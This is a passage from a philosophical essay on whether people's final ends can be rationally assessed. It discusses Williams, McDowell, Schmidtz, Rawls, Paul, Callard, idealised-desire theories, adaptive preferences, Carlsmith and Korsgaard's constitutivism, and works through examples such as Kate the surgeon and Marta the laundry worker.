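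Cadilha objects that McDowell's reply offers no criterion for telling whether a convert has come to see a reason or has simply acquired a new motivation. McDowell holds that the right view is the view of a virtuous person, and that nobody can step outside an ethical outlook to check it. Owen's family presumably believe that a military upbringing taught them to see real reasons. McDowell can say that they are wrong, but he hasn't given Owen a way to find out whether they are.

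Williams would also question how sharp the contrast is, since he says there are no fixed boundaries between rational thought and conversion. Wang (2024), in *外在理由与伦理生活* ("External reasons and ethical life"), defends McDowell by distinguishing the two more sharply. He treats conversion as a separate psychological mechanism that produces beliefs about reasons, and he holds that these beliefs can motivate people by themselves. That may be true, but such a mechanism could produce false beliefs about reasons as easily as true ones.

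McDowell has probably shown that Williams's argument doesn't rule out external reasons. But someone wondering how to live can't use a reason she would see only after a conversion, so she has to start with the motivations she already has, as she does on Williams's account.

### How Kate came to live for surgery

Williams says that deliberation can produce new ends but says little about how. In *Choosing Ends*, Schmidtz (2008) gives a detailed account that relies only on reasoning from ends to means, which most Humeans already accept.

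Schmidtz gives the example of Kate, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life but wants to settle on a career. She decides to become a surgeon and goes to medical school, and in time she practises surgery for its own sake. Schmidtz calls her teenage goal a maieutic end, after the Greek word for midwifery, because it is achieved by coming to have other ends. Kate achieves it as soon as she settles on surgery, so performing operations is not a means to it.

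Schmidtz argues that surgery need not be an instrumental end for Kate, even though she took it up to get a career, because her reasons for choosing an end can differ from her reasons for pursuing it. In his example, someone cultivates a love of writing because it will help him get a university job, and then goes on writing after he retires. If Kate had become a surgeon for prestige, she would lose her reason to operate once she stopped caring about prestige. But she was looking for a career, and although that search ended when she found one in surgery, she still has a reason to operate.

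Once Kate has a career, she still values having one, but it is no longer a goal for her to pursue. Schmidtz compares this to a parked car, which its owner values all the time but chases only if the brake fails and it rolls down the hill.

She still has to choose between surgery and the alternatives. Any career would satisfy her wish to settle on one, so that wish doesn't help her choose. Schmidtz thinks she can turn to ends she never chose, such as staying alive and being good at what she does. People already have these ends, so they don't need a reason to adopt them, but they would need a reason to reject them. That makes these ends stable enough to judge others by.

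For example, Kate loves playing jazz guitar, but her friends find her playing intolerable, and she realises that it will never make her feel competent, whereas surgery will. She can also ask how much an end would give her to live for, which is different from how important it is. Some people get more to live for from coaching children's football than from trying to end world hunger, because the larger task overwhelms them. If she still can't decide, Schmidtz thinks it is rational for her to pick something and hope to grow into it, just as someone who needs a car eventually has to buy one of several that seem equally good.

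One might expect the reasoning to stop at some end that Kate simply has. Schmidtz tries to avoid this by arranging her ends in a circle:

- Kate passes exams in order to become a surgeon.
- She practises surgery for its own sake, but she chose it in order to settle on a career.
- She wanted a career as a way of finding something to live for.
- Having something to live for strengthens her will to survive, which helps her to survive.
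- Surviving allows her to go on practising surgery, along with everything else she lives for.

In Schmidtz's example, a woman begins with a bare instinct to survive. Once she has a career, and perhaps a husband, she also has a reason to want to survive. Schmidtz compares the instinct to a launching pad, which a rocket needs at the start and then leaves behind. Her ends now support one another in a circle, and he says that if every end in the circle has a rationale, nothing remains to justify.

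The circle has content because each step depends on a factual claim that could be false. For example, a career might not strengthen Kate's will to live. But such circles are easy to construct. Kate could have built another around teaching, and a gangster could build one around his gang. Schmidtz says his account shows how final ends can be rational as choices, not that they are rational in themselves. So Kate was rational to choose surgery, but it doesn't follow that surgery is worth devoting a life to.

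### Finding out what a vague end is

Kate wanted to settle on a career, and any career would do. More often people have an end that already means something to them but is too vague to act on, such as a satisfying job or a good marriage. Aristotle said that people deliberate only about what is "toward" an end, never about the end itself. Wiggins (1980) points out in *Deliberation and Practical Reason* that the things toward an end include its constituents as well as the means of reaching it. Finding the constituents of a good life means working out what a good life is. Wiggins reads Aristotle as treating this as an intellectual problem that belongs to practical wisdom.

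On this view, a person looking for a satisfying job first has to decide what would count as one for her. Only then can she look for means, and if these turn out to be too hard or would require her to give up too much, she may try a different specification. Aurel Kolnai had already argued in "Deliberation Is of Ends" that calculating which means will produce an end isn't really deliberation. On his account, people start to deliberate when the means would require giving up something else they care about, and then they are comparing ends.

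Schmidtz isn't convinced that specifying an end is a way of assessing it. A man can deliberate about whether to wear a maroon tie, he says, without deliberating about whether to wear a suit. Henry Richardson's *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994) suggests an answer. For Richardson, a person specifies an end by adding detail about what, when, how or for whom, so that anything that satisfies the more detailed end also satisfies the original. She then tests the specification by how well it fits with her other ends, and she can revise any of them, including the end she started with. The man choosing a tie has no reason to reconsider the suit, but he might if every tie he could wear made him look like someone he despised.

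Suppose a touring ensemble offers a place to the pianist who has arranged her life around music, and her father, who lives nearby, has become frail. She wants to live for music and to be a good daughter. At first she thinks that living for music means performing as much as possible and that being a good daughter means visiting him every day, and she can't do both.

She asks what she values in music, rather than just which matters more, and thinks about the evenings she remembers best. She spent nearly all of them playing quartets with the same three friends. Winning the competition left her feeling flat. So she tries defining her end more exactly, as playing chamber music with people she knows well and getting better at it. The tour doesn't serve that end, because she would be playing with strangers.

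This changes how she sees her father. She has been spending her visits on chores, and both of them are bored. He used to sing, and he misses having people in the house. She decides that being a good daughter means keeping him company as well as keeping him safe, so she pays someone to clean and moves the quartet's rehearsals to his flat. She also notices that she had wanted the tour partly so that her old classmates would hear about it. Nothing now supports that wish, and it fades.

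Good fit alone didn't settle this. Listening to records at her father's bedside would have fitted his needs even better, and would in some sense have been living with music, but she could see immediately that it wasn't what she loved. Her original attachment limited what could count as a specification of it. She gave up one final end, the admiration of her classmates, and changed her understanding of two others, using only standards she already accepted.

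### Comparing whole lives

Rawls tests a plan of life by asking whether a person would choose it after careful and informed reflection. The test assesses all of her ends together, so it can count against an end that looks fine on its own. For instance, a dull job might be a good way for a pianist to pay for a life in music, but not if it leaves her too tired to play.

Rawls thinks people should deliberate only until a better plan is no longer worth the time and effort of looking for it. He also asks a person to see herself as one continuing being over time, and not to care more about one period than another merely because it comes sooner. She should choose so that she never needs to blame herself, however things turn out. If the quartet breaks up a year after the pianist turns down the tour, she will be sad, but she need not blame herself unless she could easily have learned that the cellist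 was planning to emigrate. Rawls adds that a person should be able to affirm her plan at each stage of her life.

The grass-counter can still pass the test. Later philosophers turned its requirement of full information into a theory of what is good for a person. The test also assumes that a person can tell how each possible life would seem to her, and that her preferences are stable enough for her to judge every life by them, but both assumptions fail for some choices.

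### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) deals with choices of this kind. Her best-known case is having a first child. In Faulkner's summary, Paul argues that nothing a person reads or hears can quite tell her what it will be like, and that the experience will also change her preferences. The person therefore can't assign a value to it in advance, so she can't choose rationally if rational choice requires her to compare expected values.

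The change in preferences would be a problem even if a woman could predict it. Suppose she now rates a life without children at 8 and a life with a child at 5, but would rate them at 4 and 9 if she had a child. She will think she chose well whether or not she becomes a mother. Rawls's requirement that she can affirm her plan at each stage doesn't help, because she can't affirm motherhood beforehand. Averaging the two sets of ratings would favour motherhood, but this assumes that a 9 after the change means the same as a 9 before it, and that both sets deserve equal weight.

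Paul suggests that people can still choose rationally if they decide by whether they want to discover who they would become. This makes the choice depend heavily on curiosity, and few parents would say they had a child to find out what it was like. Others reply that a woman deciding whether to have a child can treat the unknown value of the experience like any other uncertainty and ask how parents who resemble her have fared. Paul would say that she can't learn from their reports what it will be like for her. This seems too strict, since people often choose well on the evidence of others' experience. Schmidtz describes a student who picks philosophy partly because she expects to come to see it as good in itself. But a person can learn from such evidence only what she would come to value, not whether to judge by the values she has or by the ones she would acquire.

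In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard argues that the focus on a single moment of choice is a mistake, because people usually acquire new values by working at them over years. Her standard example is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music. She doesn't love it yet, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. But she would be disappointed if the chocolate remained her only reason for listening. Callard calls the student's reasons proleptic, meaning that the student acts in anticipation of a value she can grasp only in part. A student who takes the class to impress clients is different, since she already knows exactly what she wants from it.

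Callard thinks the student's efforts are justified by the value she is approaching, not by the desires she began with. This view falls somewhere between Williams's and McDowell's. The student reaches the new value through her own efforts rather than through a conversion that happens to her, but she couldn't have set out an argument leading to it beforehand.

Callard's account convincingly describes how people come to love music, but it also fits a recruit to a violent sect. He senses that the older members understand something he doesn't. At first he attends only for the company, and he is ashamed of that. Over several years he comes to care about the cause itself. If Callard says that the music student is approaching a real value and the recruit isn't, she is relying on a judgement about the cause that the recruit wouldn't accept.

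### The fanatic

The recruit illustrates a general worry that reflection from the inside only rearranges what a person started with. Suppose a consistent, intelligent man has come to live for driving a minority out of his country. He has specified his end in detail and dropped the friendships that didn't fit. The cause gives him a great deal to live for and uses his talents, and his comrades depend on him. He looks at his life as a whole and finds nothing to reproach himself for. He seems to pass every test described so far.

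Asking whether the fanatic approves of his own desires doesn't help. Harry Frankfurt distinguished people's desires from their higher-order desires about which desires to act on, and the fanatic may well want to be moved by his hatred. *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, a chapter on Humean conceptions of the self, objects that we would still need a reason to give the higher-order desire authority over the rest. Appealing to a further desire that approves of it raises the same problem about that desire.

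Reflection can do more than rearrange the ends a person already has. Kate ended up with an end she hadn't had in any form, and the pianist discovered that winning a competition brought her little joy. Experience can surprise people about their ends much as observation surprises them about facts. People have to assess their beliefs by means of other beliefs, and conspiracy theorists can be consistent. But reasoning about facts still does more than tidy up prejudices, because new evidence comes in whether or not it suits what people already think. Experience can likewise go against a person's ends, though it is a less reliable check, because her ends also affect what she enjoys and what disappoints her.

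The best reply to the worry is that fanatics of this kind are much rarer than the example suggests. A real fanatic probably believes false things about the people he wants to drive out. He may have avoided picturing what deportation would be like for a particular family, and he is likely to have other commitments, such as to honesty or to protecting children, that he keeps separate from the subject. Sound deliberation, as Williams describes it, includes correcting false beliefs and using the imagination, so it could address much of what is wrong with his thinking.

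Schmidtz adds a different kind of criticism, using the example of a chess grand master who finds chess supremely important partly because he is losing the ability to care about anything else. He could be as satisfied as he is capable of being and still have less to live for than he might have had, and if he tired of chess he would have nothing left to live for. Much the same could be said to the fanatic. Schmidtz is cautious about this criticism, though, because single-minded lives sometimes go well. The mathematician Paul Erdős had no home, job or family and lived out of a suitcase, yet he published around 1,500 papers and reached 83.

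It is also unclear who decides what counts as sound deliberation. Suppose the fanatic thinks that reasoning is sound only when it agrees with the leader. Williams can't accept that standard, because then almost any conclusion could count as well reasoned. But if he rejects it, he is holding the fanatic to a standard that the fanatic rejects. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* raises the possibility that Williams's view fails on its own terms because it requires a rationally sound deliberative route. A defender could reply that anyone who has beliefs is already trying to get things right. Even so, the test doesn't come purely from the fanatic's own outlook.

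A fanatic with true beliefs, a vivid imagination and no conflicting commitments would still pass these tests, and Williams would call him cruel but not irrational. So a terrible end can survive reflection from the inside. How much an end's survival counts in its favour depends on how many chances it had to fail. The pianist gave hers a fair number, many more than a man gives his if he reads only his movement's newspapers.

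The tests also differ in how much they can assess at once. Kate judged surgery by ends she left unquestioned, such as being good at her work. She couldn't have questioned all her ends together, because she would have had nothing left to judge them by. Rawls's test covers a whole plan of life, but only by using the preferences of the person whose plan it is. Otherwise, people have to examine their comprehensive ends piece by piece, keeping some fixed while they question others. Over time, they can change nearly all of their ends this way.

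Faulkner takes an example from Jonathan Lear's book *Radical Hope*. Plenty Coups was the last great chief of the Crow, a nation of nomadic hunters in North America. For a Crow warrior, courage meant planting a stick in the ground during battle and refusing to retreat from it, or striking an enemy with the stick before defeating him. When the Crow moved onto a reservation, the fighting stopped and nobody could be brave in that way again. The Crow believed that dreams revealed how the world was ordered, and Plenty Coups had dreamed of the chickadee, a bird that learns from others. Guided by this dream, they came to think of courage as listening and learning whatever they needed to know to keep their lands. They allied with the US government against their old enemies, the Sioux, and survived as a nation.

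Faulkner counts this as a conversion, because a warrior with the old idea of courage couldn't have reasoned his way to the new one. It also looks a lot like specification. The Crow still cared about courage and about surviving as a people, and they worked out what courage could be when there were no more battles. Either way, what they lived for changed almost completely, and they made the change by drawing on ideals they already held. But a warrior with the same ideals who cared a little less about the nation's survival might have concluded that courage meant fighting until he was killed. He and Plenty Coups could each have defended his conclusion by appealing to his own values.

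## What a better-informed self would want

When people reflect on their ends, they can use only what they know and can imagine, and they may know very little about the lives they have ruled out. Many philosophers have therefore judged ends by what a person would want if she knew more, an approach called idealisation. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire it. Mill held that if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, leaving morality aside, then that option does more for her well-being. This standard is still internal, because it depends on her own preferences.

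The hardest cases for this approach are people who have come to want only what they could get. Suppose Marta's parents took her out of school at nine to work in the family laundry. She had loved her lessons, and for a year she begged to go back, but there was no money, and by twelve she had stopped wanting to. She is now forty and can barely read. She says that books are for people with nothing to do, and she wants steady work, her sisters nearby and her place in the choir. A free evening class opens in the next village. Marta believes, wrongly, that adults can't learn to read well, and she has no wish to go in any case.

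### Four ways to improve on actual wants

The best-known versions of idealisation differ in what they correct and in whose wanting counts.

- Henry Sidgwick, *The Methods of Ethics* (1874): a person's good on the whole is what she would now desire if she could foresee accurately, and imagine fully, everything that would follow from each course open to her.
- Richard Brandt, *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979): a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", or if that procedure would produce it. The person repeatedly brings all the available relevant information to mind, vividly and at the right moments, and nobody tells her what to value.
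- Peter Railton, "Facts and Values" (1986): a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want or pursue, if she had full and vivid information about herself and her circumstances and made no mistakes in reasoning about facts or means.
- Michael Smith, *The Moral Problem* (1994): a person has a reason to do something in her circumstances if she would want herself to do it there were she fully rational. Being fully rational means having no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, and having desires that form a coherent and unified set. Smith adds that all fully rational people would agree on what to want for someone in those circumstances.

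Sidgwick and Railton describe what is good for a person, Brandt describes which of the person's desires are rational, and Smith describes what the person has reason to do.

Sidgwick would have Marta picture both futures accurately. If she goes, she will walk home in the dark all winter and feel stupid for months, and one day she will read a letter from her son without asking a neighbour for help. Sidgwick said the forecast has to be "emotional as well as intellectual". If she would still rather spend her evenings with her sisters, staying away is better for her by this definition. Sidgwick observed that such a definition refers only to facts about what people would desire and makes no judgement of value. He thought common sense went further and treated the calm desire for one's own good as having authority over other desires.

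Brandt pays more attention to how Marta acquired her attitudes. He thought that information would weaken several kinds of desire, including those that rest on false beliefs, generalise from an untypical example, or were exaggerated by early deprivation. Marta's schoolmaster is an untypical example. Her old humiliation would probably fade if she reminded herself, each time she felt it, that he was one unkind man. She would need many reminders, because hearing the facts once doesn't remove a feeling learned by association.

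Roughly, Brandt counts information as available if the science of the day or public evidence supports it, and as relevant if thinking about it would change what the person wants (Velleman 1988). So a fact can be relevant without being a good reason for anything. Someone who pictured digestion in detail at every meal might lose the desire to eat with friends, and Brandt would apparently have to call the lost desire irrational. The chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism* objects that he has confused conditioning with deliberation, and that his procedure separates psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones instead of rational from irrational. Brandt offered his definition as a reform of ordinary usage, so he could accept some odd results. But he would then need another reason for people to care whether their desires pass his test.

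Railton asks what the informed person would want for her actual self, which can differ from what she would want for herself. An informed Marta could already read and would gain nothing from the class. In one of Railton's examples, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk is hard to digest. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Likewise, the informed Marta would take into account Marta's tiredness and her fear of ridicule, and might want her to start by going with a friend. (Railton also applies a version of this idea to what is rational for a whole society.)

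Smith requires both that a fully rational Marta would want Marta to go and that everyone else, if fully rational, would want the same for a person in her position. Her position includes her tastes, so a wine lover and a beer lover can have reasons to visit different bars. But on his view, two fully rational people with all the facts about Marta must want the same things for her. He thinks that when people argue about reasons, they are discussing a single subject on which they could in principle agree. He accepts that if fully rational people wouldn't converge, there would be no such reasons at all. That seems risky, because people start from different desires, and making each person's desires more coherent could move them further apart, as the coherent eccentrics invented by philosophers suggest.

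### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after it, and he called wishes that change in this way to fit what a person can get "adaptive preferences". Wanting something out of reach is painful, and he thought that an unconscious process relieves the pain by changing the want. He contrasted this with character planning, in which someone deliberately trains herself to want what she can have, as the Stoics advised. Elster would say that Marta's lack of interest in school isn't autonomous, because it arose from school being closed to her. He argued against utilitarians that if people's wants shrink along with their options, a society can satisfy them by offering them very little.

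Idealisation can correct some sour grapes. The fox in the fable has a false belief, which one taste would correct. But a fox who had lost his liking for sweet things could taste the grapes and still not want them. Marta resembles both foxes. Information would correct her belief that adults can't learn, and Brandt's procedure might remove the humiliation, but she may have lost her curiosity long ago. If so, she could know everything about the class and still not care. Information may do less to correct someone's wants the more thoroughly deprivation has changed them.

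One remedy is for the better-informed self to also know where its wants came from. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, describes Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a desire to impress a friend. Marta might likewise reject her contempt for books if she learned that it began as a way to stop minding. But she might also keep it, just as people often go on loving a town when they know they came to love it because they were stuck there.

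It can also be reasonable to adapt one's wishes to a severe limit. A violinist who loses the use of two fingers may, over several years, come to love teaching. She would be worse off if she still longed to perform, and it would be strange to tell her that her love of teaching doesn't count. Elster could approve of the change if she had planned it, but few people plan such changes, and hers could have happened without her noticing. So a preference doesn't seem to be discredited just because the person didn't notice how it formed.

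Railton's version handles this better than the others, because his adviser considers what it would be good to want in the actual circumstances. When Marta was twelve and had no chance of going to school, a better-informed Marta might well have wanted her to stop longing for it. Now that the class has opened, the longing would no longer be hopeless, and the adviser might want her to recover it. Marta's parents may have wronged her even though giving up the longing was a sensible response.

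### Whether one mind can compare the lives

All four versions seem to assume that a person can understand very different lives and compare them. Sobel, Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and Velleman have argued that this may be impossible for a whole range of possible lives. In Sobel's example, someone tries to compare all the first kisses she might have had, which requires knowing what each would be like. But after she has experienced a few of them, she can no longer experience another as a person who has never kissed anyone.

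The same problem affects the comparison of Marta's two futures. Not missing books is part of what her present life is like. A woman who has read hundreds of them can't find out what that is like by spending a week in the laundry, because she will miss them. She might try each life in turn with her memory of the others erased, and then recover all the memories at once. But she would then remember Marta's contentment knowing what Marta lacked, so a life that wasn't sad might seem sad to her in memory.

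Rosati is concerned with the person who makes the comparison. How a fact affects someone depends on her character, and learning what so many lives are like would change her character. If the fully informed Marta has become worldly and a little bored, her reactions will reflect that, and the actual Marta could reasonably ask why those reactions should settle what is good for her.

One reply is to require less information. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams asked only that people avoid false beliefs, and that David Lewis asked for accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Marta can probably learn enough about one evening class to make a sensible choice without sampling every life she could have led. The weaker requirement works well for modest ends, where a person can try the alternative and stay much the same, but less well for comprehensive ends, since changing those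 usually changes the person making the comparison. Sobel thinks an idealisation loses much of its justification to the extent that it can't provide a perfect forecast, although in 2009 he still considered informed-desire theories the most plausible accounts of well-being.

### What she learns first

Even if Marta could take in all the relevant facts, she would have to meet them in some order. Let $w$ be how much she wants to study, where a positive number means that she would go to the class. She starts at −1, which is mild reluctance, and has two experiences ahead of her:

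- Books (B): she spends a month listening to good novels. This adds 3 to $w$, unless $w$ is already below −2, in which case she is too hostile to listen and nothing changes.
- Estrangement (E): she learns about women who studied and grew apart from their families. This subtracts 2 if she doesn't yet want to study, but only 1 if she does, because it then looks like a price worth paying.

The two possible orders give

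$$-1 \xrightarrow{\;B\;} 2 \xrightarrow{\;E\;} 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -1 \xrightarrow{\;E\;} -3 \xrightarrow{\;B\;} -3.$$

Both versions of Marta have the same information, and neither is mistaken about the facts, but one would go to the class and the other wouldn't. Repeating the experiences, as Brandt's procedure requires, widens the gap. After a second round in the same order, the first Marta is at 3 and the second at −5.

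These numbers are invented, but the result depends on the plausible assumption that what someone wants when she learns a fact can change how it affects her. If each experience always added or subtracted the same amount, the order wouldn't matter. Carlsmith points out that real values often form through accidents of this kind. For example, someone meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics and is into crypto, and soon he has moved to Delaware with her, started reading Seneca and made friends with libertarians.

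A defender of idealisation could say that something is good for Marta only if she would want it whatever order she learned things in. That restriction is sensible, but it leaves open whether she should go to the class, which is the question she needed to answer. Order dependence is an even bigger problem for Smith, whose view requires all fully rational people to agree about Marta's case. If coherence doesn't settle the matter, even two fully informed versions of Marta might disagree.

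### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch's article "Why Idealize?" (2005) raises a more basic objection. If wanting something makes it good for a person, why should her improved wants count for more than her actual ones? Enoch compares idealisation to maintaining a watch. Charging the battery and cleaning the mechanism make sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a well-maintained watch tracks it better. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't make the watch wrong. Similarly, Enoch thinks, improving people's desires makes sense if those desires are meant to track what is good independently of them. But someone who believes in independent goods has given up the theory that desires make things good.

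Enoch argues that idealisation can't be justified simply by saying that idealised desires give more plausible answers, because a theory needs something in its favour besides matching the answers people already accept. Lewis had defended idealisation by pointing out that people ordinarily try to imagine something more fully when they are unsure whether it would be good for them. Enoch replies that they probably do this because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are finding out about values that exist independently of their desires. He concedes that a theorist who openly proposes to revise ordinary thinking about value is in a better position, and Sobel points out that many defenders of idealisation were proposing such a revision.

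Sobel's main answer is that there is an independent fact to track, but it concerns what the option would be like, not its value. Suppose a company wants to know which flavour of ice cream someone likes best. The testers let her cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't spoil whichever flavour comes first. These precautions make sure that she is responding to the ice cream itself, and the testers can take them without any view about which flavour she ought to prefer.

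Desires in general work the same way, according to Sobel. If a woman is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart but would lose the desire if she knew what the marriage would be like, then in a sense she wants the marriage she falsely imagines rather than the one she would have. An informed desire is more truly a desire for its object, so a subjectivist can give it more weight without assuming that anything is good independently of desire. Something a person would want only if better informed also need not be alien to who they are now. For example, people ask locals where to eat because they expect to like some places they haven't heard of.

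This is a good but partial answer to Enoch. It justifies giving Marta an accurate idea of the class, but it doesn't obviously justify making her calmer or more coherent, or removing desires she wishes she didn't have, as many idealisers also want to do. The ice-cream test also depends on the taster's tastes staying the same. A year of reading could change Marta's tastes, so what the class would be like for her depends partly on how she changes. The testers have a reason to treat the toothpaste as interference, but Marta has no comparable reason for hearing about the novels before the estrangements, or the other way round. Dorsey thinks that both sides have overlooked the different roles idealisation can play, and that subjectivism requires idealisation, though not in the form most subjectivists adopt.

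### Choosing which self to ask

Carlsmith had long treated a theory of this kind as his best guess about the nature of value. He defines it as the view that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, she would have certain attitudes towards it after an idealisation procedure. Without the word "because", someone could accept the definition while holding that informed people discover what is already valuable.

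To show a difficulty with the view, Carlsmith imagines Clippy, a robot whose goal of making paperclips is written into a slot. Engineers could give Clippy more knowledge without changing the slot, and so be sure that they hadn't changed its values. But they wouldn't need an idealised Clippy to discover those values, since they could read the slot. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such slot, only a tangle of conflicting feelings and habits that the idealising procedure is supposed to turn into values. Nobody can therefore check whether a procedure has preserved someone's true values, because on this theory those values are whatever the right procedure produces.

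This matters more the more the idealised self differs from the person, and Carlsmith suspects that anyone with full information would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. He imagines his own version, galaxy Joe, showing him its ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny machines to compute something for which he has no concept. He could instead create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe is a wiser self or an alien that happened to start out as him.

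His more ordinary case is a novel that contains no falsehoods or obvious errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her idealised self reads it, egoism may come out as what she truly values. If her idealised self doesn't, she seems to be avoiding a relevant experience. Discounting any influence that would have worked whatever its message, such as an orator who can persuade people of anything, doesn't deal with the novel, which may work because of what it says. It would also count against people's love for their families and home towns, since they would have loved others if they had grown up elsewhere.

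Someone has to specify the procedure, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of doing it. Full information is the most neutral candidate, but facts alone don't tell a person how to resolve a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake. Adding empathy or vivid imagination, or asking what she would want when calm rather than angry, already expresses a view about what matters. Letting her choose the procedure lets her present opinions about how to reflect govern everything else she cares about, and those opinions could be as poor as the rest. For example, Marta might trust only the village priest to tell her what to think about.

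She could instead use the procedure that her idealised self would choose, but that is circular, and almost any procedure can pass this test. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips could also approve of the brainwashing. Nor is there an obvious place to stop adding checks. If ten copies of a person should think for a thousand years, why not a hundred copies for a billion? (The same choice arises for Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, a proposal for what an advanced AI should aim at. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* counts Railton's adviser theory among the closest antecedents of the moral theory behind it, and Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, list the choice of procedure among the open problems.)

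Carlsmith considers two replies. Most reasonable procedures might lead a person to similar values, or a good deal of vagueness might be tolerable, just as there are bald people even though baldness is vague. He expects that hardly any of his plausible idealised selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible or torture cats, so doing these things would be a mistake for him even if those selves disagreed about much else.

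On this reading, idealisation can rule out ends that depend on false beliefs, such as making a robot puppy happy in the belief that it is conscious, and ends that hardly any informed version of the person would keep. Like Williams's sound deliberation, it counts against many real fanatics but not against the coherent Caligula. It rules out Marta's staying at home because she thinks adults can't learn, but it gives no grounds for criticising her indifference if that would survive every reasonable way of informing her.

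Carlsmith doesn't think a person has to accept the verdict, even when there is one. A friend of his worried that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow such a self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just one more fact for him to respond to. People probably can do this. But if a person may reject any verdict she dislikes, idealisation becomes a source of advice and no longer determines what is good for her, and it becomes harder to say what would count as a mistake on her part.

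A commenter on the essay suggests a more modest use, which Carlsmith accepts as a reasonable heuristic. It involves improving a person's situation in small steps and letting her approve each step before she takes the next. Marta could go to the class with a friend for a month, then decide whether to continue. A different first step might have led to a different result, and she would still need to judge whether the month had taught her something or only worn down her resistance, but she would have changed only slightly by the time she made that judgement.

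## Whether being an agent commits one to certain ends

The coherent Caligula already has all the facts and has thought his life over, so neither information nor reflection will change what he wants. Constitutivists look for a standard that doesn't depend on what people happen to care about. They claim that anyone who acts is committed to certain norms or aims, because having them is part of what acting is. If they are right, Caligula is committed to this standard simply because he acts, and he falls short of it however well his desires fit together.

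Agency is usually compared to chess. Someone who wants to play chess has to move her bishops diagonally, and nobody needs to persuade her that diagonal moves are valuable. But she can always stop playing. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that constitutivists therefore have to show both that norms with real content follow from the nature of agency and that people can't stop being agents in the way they can stop playing chess.

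### Korsgaard on means and ends

Most philosophers accept that reason requires people to take the means to their ends, and argue about whether it requires anything else. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, asks why it requires even that much. Her answer can be set out using Broome's man, who intends to live but sits singing on the windowsill of a burning hotel:

1. A norm can guide someone only if she could violate it.
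2. Suppose a person's end is simply whatever she wants most when she acts. Then she can't fail to take the means to it. The singing man evidently wanted his song more than his life, so he made no mistake.
3. So if people can make this mistake, an end must be something a person commits herself to, and stays committed to when she would rather do something else.
4. A commitment can hold her to the means only if something makes the end worth pursuing. Otherwise she could drop the end whenever the means became unpleasant, and nobody could say she had gone wrong.
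5. So reason requires her to take the means only if it also supplies a standard for ends.
6. So taking the means can't be the only thing that practical reason requires.

The second step is aimed at followers of Hume. Korsgaard also rejects the rationalist view that the principle is simply a truth that people perceive through reason, because the singing man could agree that it is true and keep singing. She thinks it binds people because they give it to themselves in willing an end, and that moral principles bind them in the same way.

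The fourth step is the weakest. Jo, who intends a violent killing but won't use the cleaver it requires, can become coherent by giving up the killing. If the only irrational thing is to intend an end while refusing the means, reason needs no standard for ends. Korsgaard can reply that this makes the requirement too easy to meet. A student who gives up her degree whenever an essay is due and resumes it the next morning is never incoherent at any one moment, but she is clearly failing at something. A Humean can explain this failure by the fact that she gets less of what she wants over the year than she would by sticking to a plan.

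The third and fourth steps also treat choosing an end as endorsing it, which Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, calls a normative interpretation of choice. That makes weakness of will hard to describe. Suppose a man who has resolved to stop smoking thinks he has no good reason to smoke tonight, but gives in and carefully plans a trip to the shop, taking cash so that his wife won't see the payment. Forgetting the cash would be a blunder, even though he doesn't think the cigarettes are worth buying. Wallace calls this kind of competence cleverness, and thinks a theory of the will should allow for it.

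Others could accept that either both means and ends are subject to requirements or neither is, and conclude that neither is. Millgram reads Hume as holding this view. In *Against All Reason?*, Finlay (2009) is sceptical about the instrumental norm from within the Humean tradition, which holds that reason works out what would serve people's desires but doesn't itself require anything of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists a milder possibility, that coherence is only a standard of proper functioning and doesn't give anyone a reason to meet it.

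*The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* concludes that it is incoherent to treat the instrumental principle as the only requirement of practical reason. I think the argument works against Humeans who say that having an end, however pointless, gives a person a genuine reason to pursue it. It doesn't refute those who ask only for coherence.

### From some standard to a particular one

Even if Korsgaard is right that each person needs something to make her ends worth pursuing, it doesn't follow that everyone needs the same thing. A gangster might judge all his ends by loyalty to his gang, and a nun might judge hers by the will of God.

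Korsgaard proposes the capacity to choose ends as the common standard. She says that a person's willing an end "in a sense makes it good". A pianist thinks playing is worthwhile, and on Korsgaard's view it is worthwhile because it suits creatures like her and she has chosen it. The pianist must therefore see her capacity to choose as the source of that value, and so as valuable in itself. Since other people have the same capacity, she must value it in them too. If this is right, Caligula is undermining the capacity that makes his own ends worth pursuing.

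Two of these moves are doubtful. The source of a thing's value needn't be valuable itself. An illness makes a medicine valuable to the patient, but she would be better off without the illness. Caligula could also say that his choices make things good for him and his victims' choices make things good for them. Reath notes in *Setting Ends for Oneself through Reason* that Korsgaard has made both a strong and a weaker claim about adopting an end rationally. The strong claim is that doing so gives every rational agent a reason to promote the end. The weaker one is that it gives the end a special status for the person who adopts it. Only the strong claim implies that Caligula has a reason to care about anyone else's ends.

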